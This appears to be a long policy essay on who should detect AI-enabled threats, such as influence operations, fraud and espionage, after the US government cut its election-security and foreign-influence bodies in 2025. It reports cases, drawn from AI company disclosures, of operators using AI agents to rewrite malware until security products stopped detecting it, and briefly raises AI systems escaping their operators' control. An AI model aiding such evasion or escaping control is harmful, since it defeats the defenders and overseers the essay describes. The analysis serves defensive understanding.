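# Who Should Detect AI-Enabled Threats When Government Capacity Withdraws

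## What does it take to detect an AI-enabled threat?

An AI-enabled threat is a harmful act by people who use AI tools for part of the work. The act may be a network intrusion, a fraud, a covert political campaign or a plan for violence. The AI tool may draft or translate messages, write malicious software or carry out some steps by itself. To detect such acts, AI companies examine how customers use their models, social media platforms look for fake accounts, security firms monitor their clients' networks, and governments use police and intelligence agencies. In 2025 the United States government closed or cut several bodies that had tracked foreign influence and supported election offices, while AI companies, private intelligence firms and other governments kept publishing their own findings. Who should do the detecting now is an open question, and it is hard to answer without knowing what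 detection involves.

AI-enabled threats vary a great deal. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include a network of fake dating apps, surveillance systems for monitoring dissidents, and a Russian-speaking espionage operator whose AI agents registered web domains, sent deceptive emails and rebuilt malicious software whenever a security product flagged it. Even in the most automated intrusions, people chose the targets.

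That human choice separates an AI-enabled threat from an AI system that itself misbehaves, for example by escaping its operators' control. No one is funding a runaway system, and it may have no customer account for a company to close. It may still leave traces, but they are different ones, so detecting it is a separate task. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of detecting loss of control from public sources, concluded that existing investigative methods could give useful early warning if adapted, and that teams would need both people who understand AI and people who know how to run an investigation.

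### Five steps

Someone has to notice a signal, investigate it, attribute it, warn the people at risk, and act. These steps overlap and can happen in a different order, but each has different requirements, so an organisation can be good at one and bad at another.

Detecting a threat requires being able to see the unusual activity and having some idea of what normal activity looks like. Anthropic's investigators spotted one network on 11 September 2025, when supposedly independent news sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Investigators can also look for technical signals called indicators. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, defines an indicator as a technical trace suggesting that an attack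 is coming, under way or already done. It might be a server's internet address, the subject line of a malicious email, or a file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Indicators are easy to share because a machine can search for them. They also become outdated, and AI speeds that up. The espionage operator's agents kept altering their software until security products stopped recognising it, so a hash of last week's version would no longer match.

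Investigators gather evidence to turn a single signal into a fuller account of a threat. The investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with social media posts that users had written with the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. The posts promoted the "International Burke Institute", supposedly a community of experts in Israel. Investigators checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One, about migration, carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. None of the articles came from ChatGPT, so OpenAI could find the pattern only by searching the open web as well as its own records. Such work produces threat intelligence, which Johnson and colleagues distinguish from raw threat information because someone has added enough analysis and context to support a decision. OpenAI classed the Burke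 Institute campaign as a covert influence operation, meaning a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. A foreign influence operation is one run by a foreign state or its agents.

Attribution means judging who is behind an operation. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, sort the evidence by what it concerns (technical traces, behaviour or context) and by who can access it, since some is public, some belongs to companies and some is a state secret. Microsoft's analysts built their own method on this framework. According to *An attribution model for influence operations* (2024), they rely mostly on open sources and add data from platforms only in limited circumstances.

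Attribution is often incomplete. OpenAI could place the Burke Institute's promoters in Russia, but it could not work out how they were related to a handful of real people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm which customers had paid. Investigators used to treat skill as a sign of state involvement, but Anthropic no longer trusts it because a lone criminal with AI can now sustain a campaign that would have taken a skilled team a year earlier.

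A warning needs a recipient, a channel and a message the recipient can use. Johnson and colleagues quote Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security on the ideal, which is for "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". They also list obstacles. A government may classify what it knows, and the clearances a company would need to read it take time and money to get and exclude many foreign staff. Sharing can tip off the attacker, who then switches targets or methods. Trust takes effort to build, which is a reason to start before an emergency.

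Some warnings are useful only if they arrive within hours. On 20 October 2026 a probable deepfake falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a Texas Senate seat, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, describes the episode in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. More than 850,000 people watched the video within a day, before the platform X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, and other independent researchers tied the video to a Russia-linked group known as Storm-1516. The monitoring company NewsGuard found that chatbots from Google and Microsoft were repeating the accusation by the next morning. Those two companies therefore needed a warning too, because their own products were spreading the claim.

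The last step is to act. An AI company can ban a user, a platform can suspend an account, a security firm can block a server, and a state can prosecute. Any one of these actions seldom ends an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

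### Four viewpoints

An AI company sees prompts and accounts, which sometimes reveal the plan behind an operation. The Chinese user's status reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts across scores of platforms. No platform could have pieced together the whole operation from its own posts. Russian operatives made a similar mistake. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that they used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, and that these updates shed light on campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

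An AI company can't see what happens to text after it leaves its chatbot. OpenAI believed that one romance scam in Cambodia was targeting hundreds of victims at a time, but its main evidence was what the scammers had typed, and it could not verify the figures. Offenders also spread their work over several models, including open-weight models that anyone can download and run where the developer can't monitor them. Many of their requests also look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts requests such as translation or web design in a "gray zone" because they could come from a scammer or a legitimate business.

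A social platform can see posts, when each account was opened, which internet addresses its owner logs in from, and which other accounts act in step with it. Offenders' efforts to falsify these records suggest how valuable they are. A Turkish company whose election-manipulation service Anthropic uncovered ran about a thousand fake X accounts aimed at Malaysia, and its software aged each account before use and regularly renewed its cookies and internet addresses. The platform cannot directly see how the text was produced or who is paying.

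A security firm sees its clients' machines. Johnson and colleagues list log data such as connection times, source and destination addresses, running processes, file fingerprints, and the history of typed commands. This is the best evidence of how an intruder got in and what they took. It reveals little about motive, and it covers only those who have hired a firm or run similar tools themselves, which a small political campaign may not have done.

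A state can collect information secretly by intercepting messages or recruiting informants. It can compel banks, hosting companies and telephone operators to hand over records, and it can punish. These powers matter most when money is involved. Brandt recalls that in 2024 Russia funnelled payments to prominent right-leaning American influencers, and US prosecutors indicted two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, over the scheme. Chat logs and post histories would rarely have supported such a case. However, the state is often least free to show its best evidence.

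### An invented operation

Suppose a contractor for a foreign government wants a candidate for the US Senate, call her Ellen Marsh, to lose. Four people do the work. They reach a chatbot through a VPN, which hides where a connection comes from, and have it draft comments in the voices of local voters. They post the comments from 60 fake personas on a social platform. They also clone a real regional newspaper's website at an address one letter off from the original. They phish an aide on the Marsh campaign with a false password-reset notice and read the aide's mail for nine days. Then they publish one real email on the cloned site with two sentences changed, and the personas share the link.

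| Holder | What it has | What it could conclude alone | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Foreign-language prompts asking for comments by "Americans"; weekly summaries for a supervisor | Someone abroad is probably running covert comments against Marsh | Whether the comments reached anyone; the stolen mailbox |
| Social platform | 60 accounts, all new, with overlapping logins and one favourite link | The accounts are fake and work together | Who runs them; whether the linked story is false |
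| Security firm, if the campaign has one | A strange login to the aide's mailbox; the false reset page | An outsider stole a password | The purpose, since it looks like ordinary crime |
| State | An intercepted message about paying for "the autumn project" | A foreign ministry is funding something to do with a US election | Which race, which websites, whom to warn |

Each holder could act usefully on its own row. The AI company could ban the accounts, the platform could suspend the personas, and the security firm could reset the password. But the operators would open new accounts, and the doctored email would stay online.

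Comparing the rows shows that the false reset page in the security firm's evidence shares a server with the cloned newspaper, which ties the theft to the story. One of the weekly summaries mentions the newspaper, which connects the chatbot accounts as well. The payment in the intercept was made two days before someone registered the site. Before this comparison, no one could say that the email was a genuine message, stolen and then altered, or that a foreign government paid for the job. The aide, who is not one of the four, has the original email that proves the alteration and can publish it once someone explains where the fake came from.

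Combining evidence also reduces false positives. If 100 of a service's million accounts belong to an operation, a test that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will flag 90 of the operation's accounts and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its flags will be correct. A second test with the same error rates on the flagged accounts would leave 81 of the operation's accounts and about 100 innocent ones. A third would leave about 73 of the operation's accounts and one innocent one.

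The arithmetic holds only if the tests' errors are independent, and they often aren't when evidence is shared. Johnson and colleagues point out that contributors to sharing groups may insist on anonymity, and that recipients then cannot tell whether two reports come from separate sources. If three organisations pass along one analyst's mistake, it looks just like three confirmations. Pooling also reduces privacy, because nearly all of those 10,089 flagged accounts belong to people who did nothing wrong, and each additional organisation that examines them reads more innocent conversations.

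Real cases have come close to the invented one. Anthropic connected Politology, a Russian influence organisation that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group, to a covert operation that fed propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic first learned of that network from outside investigators, the All Eyes on Wagner project. A month later, OpenAI found evidence linking Politology to a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for, Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Each company held part of what may be one organisation's work on two continents, and outsiders can connect the parts only because both companies published their findings.

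Companies that publish their findings face a credibility problem because outsiders cannot inspect their private evidence. Hybrid CoE's *Attribution of information influence operations is broken*, a summary of Pamment and Smith's work, argues that holders of classified and proprietary evidence need capable open-source researchers if they want their attributions to be seen as apolitical.

### The question, and four kinds of withdrawal

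For each of the five steps, someone must decide who should do it, who should pay for it and who should answer for mistakes. These need not be the same organisation. A government could pay for warnings that a non-profit organisation sends out, or an AI company could investigate at its own expense and leave others to name the foreign state responsible. In the invented case, a mistake could mean that Marsh's campaign never hears about the stolen mailbox, or that a platform suspends 60 real voters who happen to share a link and an opinion. A user who loses an account over a misread prompt may have little recourse beyond the company's own appeals form, whereas a defendant can contest a prosecutor's charge in court.

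Government withdrawal also takes several forms. An agency can lose staff, leaving nobody to use the legal powers it still has. It can lose funding, so that a service it used to provide for free must find paying members or close. The legal protection that lets a firm share what it has seen without fear of a lawsuit can also lapse. The firm's analysts then see as much as before, but its lawyers may not let them share it.

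The fourth loss, of willingness to share, is harder to measure because the offices and budgets may all still be there. In mid-October 2026, three weeks before the US midterm elections, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted officials and others who described weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. Nine days later, *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (Meduza, 2026) reported that US intelligence had traced a run of fake celebrity videos against Democratic candidates to Russia. Two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, had made the finding public by telling Politico.

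## What did the US government build against election interference, and why did it pull back?

Two years before Senator Warner and Representative Himes told Politico about the fake celebrity videos, federal agencies published such findings themselves. During the 2024 presidential campaign, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, and other agencies issued public statements about foreign threats to the election, sometimes more than once a week. Matishak (2026) reported in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* that officials said in September 2026 they would release no such warnings before the midterms. Between those dates, the government closed or shrank most of the defenses against election interference it had built since 2016. Its stated reasons concerned Americans' speech more than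 the actions of foreign states.

### What Washington built

From 2015 to 2017, Russian military intelligence and the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company whose staff posed as ordinary Americans online, interfered in US politics. Platforms were not looking for such accounts, and thousands of them gathered followers. DiResta and Jurecic (2025) trace the federal response in *The Rise and Fall of America's Response to Foreign Election Meddling*. DiResta took part in the work they describe while at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre that critics of that work later singled out.

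The US government had to respond to two problems, foreign influence and election interference. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026), James Lindsay explains that foreign influence targets what voters think or what candidates and parties do, while election interference targets the running of the vote or the count. Fake news sites are an example of influence. Examples of interference include ransomware that locks up a county's voting data and bomb threats that empty polling places.

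The State Department's Global Engagement Center started as an effort against Islamic State propaganda. In 2016, Congress passed a bipartisan law that expanded its mission to countering foreign propaganda and disinformation that threatened US security interests. In the autumn of 2017, the FBI set up the Foreign Influence Task Force, whose operators and analysts investigated covert campaigns targeting American democratic institutions. The task force also talked to social media companies and sometimes gave them information about suspicious activity, which they could use or ignore.

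CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), dates from November 2018 and helped states protect their voting systems. It tested networks for weaknesses, briefed officials on threats and ran tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency such as an attack on the eve of a vote. All 50 states took part in its programmes, largely because the agency had no power over how states run elections, according to *Ahead of Midterm Elections, Warner Presses DHS* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. CISA also ran a war room at every federal election from 2018 to 2024. Staff there swapped intelligence with state and local officials and updated reporters every few hours, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A small group within CISA worked on false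 information about elections, and that work led to most of the agency's later trouble.

The last of the four bodies was the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Congress established within ODNI in December 2019 to bring together the intelligence agencies' knowledge. Donald Trump was president when the FBI task force, CISA and this center were created.

Companies and universities built their own teams over the same years. Facebook and Twitter hired investigators, some of them from the FBI or the intelligence agencies, and began publishing reports on the fake networks they removed. Meta occasionally credited a government tip in its reports. Researchers then checked the companies' data independently. DiResta and Jurecic mention a joint analysis by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika that exposed a Pentagon influence operation.

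### The public warnings of 2024

In 2024 this arrangement got information to voters quickly. In August the FBI, ODNI and CISA named Iran as the hacker of Trump's campaign. In October a video seemed to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Trump. It came from Storm-1516, the Russia-linked group that made the Talarico video two years later. The three agencies publicly blamed Russia a day after the Bucks County video appeared. The county could say the ballots were fake, and a platform could remove the video, but neither could say with much authority who had made it.

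The warnings did not favor one party. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and security, the Foreign Malign Influence Center compared the strategies of Russia, China and Iran, including which candidate each preferred, and was careful to explain that Iran wanted to damage Trump's candidacy.

A classified review that the agencies finished in 2025 found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the 2024 election. Matishak's sources said that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns, that Russia's was the most significant and favoured Trump over Kamala Harris, and that China had targeted particular races. This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the warnings worked. Reviews of the 2020 and 2022 elections had reached similar conclusions, and found that foreign states avoided hacking voting systems because it was technically difficult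 and they thought influence campaigns worked better.

The system was also smaller in 2024 than in 2020. According to DiResta and Jurecic, CISA and the FBI task force had already begun to distance themselves from technology companies and election workers, and Meta had said publicly that the government no longer contacted it even about hostile foreign actors. The agencies still warned the public but had largely stopped alerting the platforms. They pulled back because of a dispute that began with the 2020 election.

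### Switchboarding and the Election Integrity Partnership

In 2020, election officials could report false posts about voting to CISA, which forwarded the reports to the platforms. CISA called this switchboarding. A county clerk who saw a post giving the wrong closing time for the polls, for example, could report it to CISA directly or through the election ISAC, the organisation in which election offices share threat information. The platform then checked the post against its own rules and removed it, labelled it or left it alone. CISA usually attached a note saying that it would take no action, favourable or unfavourable, based on the company's decision. It stopped switchboarding before the 2022 midterms.

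The clerk's case is easy because closing time is a fact that she is in a position to know. But an official could use the same channel to report a post claiming that the county's voting machines switch votes. That post may be a lie, an honest suspicion or an angry exaggeration, and the official has a stake in how it is judged.

A second channel ran through universities. Before the 2020 election, the Stanford Internet Observatory, Graphika, the Digital Forensic Research Lab and the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public founded the Election Integrity Partnership. Its analysts tracked viral claims that misled people about voting or sought to discredit the result. They sometimes alerted election officials, who could publish a correction, or platforms, which could act on the posts. The founders had expected foreign interference. Iran, Russia and China ran operations that year,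 but the claims that spread furthest came mainly from American influencers and Trump. One such claim was that officials had handed out Sharpie pens to spoil ballots in pro-Trump districts.

By the partnership's own count, platforms labelled, removed or otherwise restricted about a third of the links it reported and took no action on the rest. Both sides of the dispute can cite that figure, because it suggests that companies felt free to refuse but also means that reports from a private group with government contacts affected many Americans' posts.

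After Republicans won the House in the 2022 midterms, Representative Jim Jordan led a subcommittee on what it called the weaponization of the federal government. Its June 2023 staff report, *The Weaponization of CISA*, accused the agency of straying from protecting infrastructure into policing Americans' speech, and called it the "nerve center" of federal censorship. CISA did broaden its work in 2021, when it turned a task force on foreign influence into a team that dealt with false information from any source, including domestic ones. A second staff report, in November 2023, accused the partnership of doing for the government what the Constitution forbids the government to do itself. Its best evidence was a 2020 email in which a member of one of the founding groups wrote that they had set up the partnership at the request of DHS and CISA. Stanford's researchers answered that the idea came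 from students who had interned at CISA and noticed that election officials had nowhere to report false information.

DiResta and Jurecic consider the campaign baseless and describe a cycle in which partisan outlets amplified insinuations, the subcommittee issued subpoenas, and activist groups sued. The campaign was effective, as many of the people it targeted stopped speaking publicly and Stanford closed the observatory's election work.

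### What the courts decided

Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued the Biden administration in 2022, alleging that officials pressured platforms into suppressing posts about Covid-19, Hunter Biden's laptop and the 2020 election. In July 2023 Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, barred many agencies from much of their contact with platforms, and an appeals court narrowed the order. The government took the case to the Supreme Court as *Murthy v. Missouri*.

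The Court reversed on 26 June 2024 by six votes to three (SCOTUSblog, *Murthy v. Missouri*). It ruled only on standing, which requires a person who sues to have suffered an injury that the defendant caused and that the court's order would probably relieve. Justice Amy Coney Barrett found no "concrete link" between what the officials did and the restrictions the plaintiffs complained of (Howe 2024, *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*). The majority therefore never decided whether any official had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

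Justice Samuel Alito thought that at least one plaintiff, Jill Hines, had shown the link. The White House had prompted Facebook to change its policies, he reasoned, and Facebook was restricting Hines's posts about Covid-19 when she sued, so the White House was at least a partial cause. The National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court rules on government pressure* quotes him as saying that the White House's campaign had "all the hallmarks of coercion". This is the most serious judicial statement of the censorship argument, but it concerns the White House and a pandemic, so it has little bearing on CISA's forwarded emails or the FBI's tips about Russian accounts.

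Trump took office seven months later and on his first day signed an order titled *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship*. It forbade officials to use federal resources to abridge Americans' speech and directed the attorney general to investigate what the previous administration had done. In March 2026 his administration settled the lawsuit with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. The decree binds the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA for ten years, but not the FBI. The Louisiana Attorney General noted that the state can now enforce it.

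The office of Senator Eric Schmitt, who had brought the suit as Missouri's attorney general, overstated the settlement in *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) by saying it concluded that the government had censored protected speech. The passage about infringed speech rights in the Missouri Attorney General's *Consent Decree* is quoted from Trump's order. By 2026 the plaintiffs and defendants agreed about the Biden years, so nobody in the case had a reason to contest the claim, and no court had tested it at trial.

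The decree is also fairly narrow. The Foundation for Freedom Online, a campaign group that accuses CISA of a leading role in political censorship before the 2020 election, describes it in *Free Speech Win* as a ban on threatening companies with legal, regulatory or economic penalties to make them remove protected speech. An agency could obey the ban and still tell a platform which accounts it believes a Russian contractor runs.

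### The case for withdrawal and the case against it

The argument for pulling back starts from the government's power over the companies. When an official asks a platform to review a post, the platform has a reason to comply regardless of its own rules, because the official's colleagues can open an investigation. The post's author never sees the request, so she cannot answer it. After *Murthy* she will find it hard to sue, because she would need to show which official caused which removal, and that is harder to show when officials apply pressure quietly.

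Another part of the argument is that a programme against foreign speech will come to cover domestic speech too. Covert operators imitate Americans and repeat what Americans already say, so anyone looking for them ends up reading what Americans write. The 2020 partnership set out with foreign interference in mind but spent much of its effort on domestic rumours, some of them about the competence of the same officials who reported them. Even DiResta and Jurecic grant that the government sometimes misidentified foreign operations, that people sometimes exaggerated the threat, and that campaigns caught early show little sign of having had an effect. Lindsay adds that nobody can separate the effect of such campaigns on votes from everything else that influences voters. On this view, a government should have stronger evidence of harm before it tries to influence what people may read.

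The defence of this work is that officials sent information and companies decided what to do with it, refusing about as often as one would expect if they felt free to. If a clerk may not tell a platform that its users are seeing the wrong polling hours, the clerk can do little for a voter who arrives too late. Most of the federal work also left speech in place. When ODNI announced that Russia had made a video, people could still watch it, and they now knew who had made it. An agent of a foreign state posing as a Pennsylvania voter has a weak claim to protection for that impersonation.

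Defenders also point out that the Russian accounts of 2015–2017 grew large because nobody was searching for them. DiResta and Jurecic argue that open contact let agencies, companies and outside researchers correct one another's mistakes, including the government's. They add that an administration unhappy with the teams could have appointed its own people to run them or pressed for more transparency.

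Whether the withdrawal was justified depends a good deal on which activities it ended. The free-speech objection is strong when an official asks a platform to reconsider hosting an American's opinion, and the companies' freedom to refuse only partly answers it. The objection is weaker when the government gives a platform a tip about accounts that a foreign intelligence service runs, although a wrong tip can silence a real person. When the government issues a public warning in its own name, the worry is that officials will slant it for political reasons, and the remedy is to show the evidence. The objection doesn't apply to testing a voter database for security holes, because that involves no one's speech.

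### The closures

| Body | What happened | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| Global Engagement Center (State Department) | Closed in December 2024, after Congress failed to extend it; the department shut the small successor office in April 2025 | Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the office had worked to silence Americans |
| Foreign Influence Task Force (FBI) | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it on 5 February 2025 | To free resources for more pressing priorities and end risks of "weaponization" |
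| Election-security work (CISA) | Staff on leave in February 2025; all election-specific work paused by 4 March 2025 | To review past work on false information and return the agency to its legal mission |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center (ODNI) | Director Tulsi Gabbard announced on 20 August 2025 that other intelligence offices would absorb its reduced functions | Gabbard's office called it redundant and said the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing speech |

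The Global Engagement Center, with about 120 staff, was the first to go. Congress let its mandate lapse before Trump took office, after House Republicans and Elon Musk had accused it of censorship. Defense One's account of the April closure, *Shuttering of State office leaves US largely defenseless against foreign influence warfare* (2025), took its headline from alarmed officials.

Bondi's memo explained the task force's closure in one sentence. The same memo cut back prosecutions under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for a foreign government to disclose it. Bondi wrote of "abuse of prosecutorial discretion" but, as DiResta and Jurecic observe, did not identify an abusive case. Seven months earlier, the Justice Department's inspector general had recommended that the department do more against foreign influence. The Daily Herald's *Trump administration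 cuts teams that fight foreign election interference* reported that the closure alarmed state election officials.

CISA first put on leave its staff who worked on foreign disinformation and a team of ten regional election security advisers, two people with direct knowledge told NPR (2025). Warner wrote to DHS in May 2026 that the administration had since fired over a third of the agency's career workforce. He added that the proposed 2027 DHS budget would cut 14 more election-security employees and the election programme's entire budget.

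The Alliance for Securing Democracy, which tracks foreign influence, called the Foreign Malign Influence Center the last federal body dedicated to such efforts. Issue One, which campaigns for political reform, described a systematic dismantling of the country's cyber defences in *America Exposed* (2025). Both groups opposed the cuts. The intelligence agencies kept collecting, and in 2026 they were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns and reporting on them in secret, so the claim that the country was left "largely defenseless" went too far. The closures mostly removed the staff who put those findings together and passed them to people outside the government.

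### Did the cuts keep to the line between speech and cyber-defence?

The administration said it was separating work on false information from the protection of voting systems. Bridget Bean, then CISA's acting director, told employees that the agency must be "focused exclusively on executing its cyber and physical security mission", according to a memo quoted in NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*. Had the cuts followed that rule, they would have removed the staff who worked on false information and spared those who protect voting systems.

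CISA's own letter to Congress describes a pullback that went beyond its work on false information. On 4 March 2025, CISA (2025) told Representative Joseph Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees elections, that it had finished an initial review focused on false information. It said it had "paused all elections security-focused activities" during a further review of funding, services and positions. It had also ended federal funding for several activities of the election ISAC, saying the work no longer served the department's priorities. The regional advisers on leave had helped election offices with security. DiResta and Jurecic note that Politico found at least one employee on leave who had never worked on false information and had protected election infrastructure from cyberattacks.

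The administration can partly defend the change. The election ISAC itself collected reports of false posts in 2020, so its funding did support some of the disputed work. The letter also promised that election offices, while losing their special programme, would keep the services CISA offers any critical sector: threat information, security assessments, tabletop exercises and help recovering from attacks. DHS defended the change more bluntly in its statement to NOTUS, saying that under Biden a "ballooning budget" had hidden censorship and electioneering at CISA.

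On the public evidence, the cuts went well beyond the limit the administration set for itself. Three state election officials told NOTUS in 2026 that CISA had stopped providing election-focused cybersecurity support and was less able to connect states with federal agencies and one another during an attack. Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, said his state had 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none in 2026 as of July. The comparison is between a presidential year and part of a midterm year, but that difference alone does not explain a drop to zero. CISA said it completed its review in March 2025 but has not published it, so outsiders cannot check whether anything in it justified cutting the technical work.

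### Federal contact with states and companies before the midterms

OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025) reported that CISA was largely absent from the November 2025 elections, which were held in a handful of states. Paul Lux, the chair of the election ISAC, said in Bloomberg Government's *US Elections Face Security Test as DHS Cuts Local Support* (2025) that the agency had given up its Election Day situation room.

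States replaced what federal services they could. Minnesota hired private companies to test its networks and run its tabletop exercises. Its secretary of state, Steve Simon, a Democrat, told NOTUS that the state had found substitutes for almost all of the federal services except intelligence briefings, which he said were not something "we can just go to a store and buy." Several states were paying fees for information-sharing that the federal government used to fund. Counties often had less to spend. In a 2025 survey of 858 local election officials by the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, 61 percent were concerned about CISA's cuts and 87 percent thought it important that states and localities fill the gaps, according to StateScoop. A year later, 75 percent said that their state or local governments had provided no extra resources to fill them, the Brennan Center (2026) reported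 in a statement to Congress.

CISA still held a conference call with state officials in August 2026, 85 days before the vote. Landers and Adams's *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away* describes it as one of the agency's first broad outreach efforts. In September, Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Morelle wrote that time was running out and asked DHS to fund election security, as Congress had provided for in April, according to NPR's *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms* (2026).

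Congress was also getting information late. A report on foreign threats to the midterms was due in May, 180 days before the vote, but Matishak reported in September that the administration had only recently delivered it. Officials from four agencies then briefed staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee and members of the House Intelligence Committee. They said AI tools had widened the range of actors to include the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and other groups with few resources. The officials planned two more classified reports before the election and nothing for the public. Himes got a promise of real-time updates for his committee.

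By 1 November, nearly a dozen election security experts had told CNN that intelligence officials were following foreign campaigns but could no longer easily inform election officials about them. CNN judged the channels between the two groups to be at their weakest since 2016 (quoted in Political Wire, *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026). The Washington Post had reported much the same a month earlier (quoted in Political Wire, *With Threats to Midterms, States Say Trump Isn't Helping*, 2026).

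Less is public about the government's contact with technology companies. DiMolfetta's sources said in October that it had weakened, but nobody has published a count of tips to platforms before and after the closures. DiResta and Jurecic concluded in February 2025 that the companies were largely on their own. Private contact had already dropped off before the 2024 election, so the midterms cannot have been the first national vote in which platforms had little of it.

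Not every state official was worried. Denny Hoskins, Missouri's Republican secretary of state, said he had the utmost confidence that the administration could deal with attackers, though he also said people try to hack into his state's election files every day. Raffensperger and Simon both regretted the loss of federal help but said their states were ready. Simon thought the federal government had gone back to its 2016 mindset but the states had not.

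Some of the damage was to trust, which new staff would not quickly restore. In July 2026 Trump warned in a televised address that American elections were vulnerable to foreign attack and accused China of illicitly acquiring 220 million voter files. Matishak notes that this voter data is publicly accessible and that the documents the White House released revealed no new weaknesses in election systems. Warner asked CISA to resume its work, but without "decontextualized or misrepresented threat intelligence" from the administration. More than a dozen state and local officials were hiring outside lawyers in case the administration demanded sensitive voting records, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US officials prepare for chaos as Donald Trump aims to swing midterms*. CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* (2026) reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence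 committees had rehearsed what to do if Trump himself alleged foreign interference. An official who fears a federal subpoena will hesitate to report a breach to a federal agency and may doubt any warning it sends.

### What happened, and how much of it anyone measured

The vote on 3 November 2026 passed without a known attack on the count. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*, reported a bomb threat that briefly moved voting outdoors at an Ohio polling place, and equipment problems in New York and Florida that prompted unfounded claims of Democratic interference. PBS News' *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026) found no verified malfeasance in the hours before the polls closed. These same-day accounts would not reveal an intruder who meant to stay hidden, but they are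 consistent with what Himes said in October after classified briefings. According to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), he saw a robust influence effort but no sign that any foreign state had the capability or intent to interfere with the voting itself.

Influence is harder to assess, but researchers at Clemson University have measured one part of it. They studied 11 false stories about corruption by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that Storm-1516 had spread over about a year and a half. Each story contained a word that people had almost never used about him, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". The team measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained that word, before and after the story appeared. In the week after a story appeared, the share averaged about 8 percent, two of the researchers told Jackson and Hendrix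 (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. That is a large share for an invented story. The measure covers only discussion on one platform of well-documented stories with distinctive words, and it doesn't show whether people believed the stories or voted differently because of them.

No one has measured the effect of the federal withdrawal. Published evidence shows that Georgia's briefings stopped, public warnings went from weekly to none, and most local offices got no replacement money. So far, no published case confirms the fear that an attack succeeded because a warning never arrived. The quiet Election Day doesn't rule that out, since a country that warns less also learns less about what it missed. An official review might help, but these come slowly. The public version of the 2022 midterms review dates from December 2023, and the 2024 election review, which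 the government was supposed to declassify in 2025, was still secret in September 2026.

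## How well have information-sharing centers worked?

In March 2025, CISA halted its election work and stopped funding the election information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). An ISAC is a member organisation through which firms or public bodies in one sector exchange threat information. Its analysts try to combine evidence that members hold separately, which nobody did in the invented operation against Ellen Marsh. The first ISACs are more than 25 years old, so there is a long record of whether organisations will share what they see.

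The centers began with Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Bill Clinton issued on 22 May 1998. Private companies owned most of the country's banks, power grids and telephone networks, and the directive told officials to encourage those companies to set up the centers. According to *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003), members were to tell one another about breaches and how to prevent them, and to receive threat information from government agencies.

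The directive left the design to each industry, and the centers found money in different ways. The finance ISAC, founded in 1999, lives on its members' dues. States, counties and towns had less to spend. A non-profit organisation, the Center for Internet Security, runs the multi-state ISAC for them and launched the election ISAC in 2018. Federal money let it offer both for little or nothing, according to Governing's *The Feds Cut Funding for Election Cybersecurity. How Will Public Officials Adapt?*

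### How a report becomes a warning

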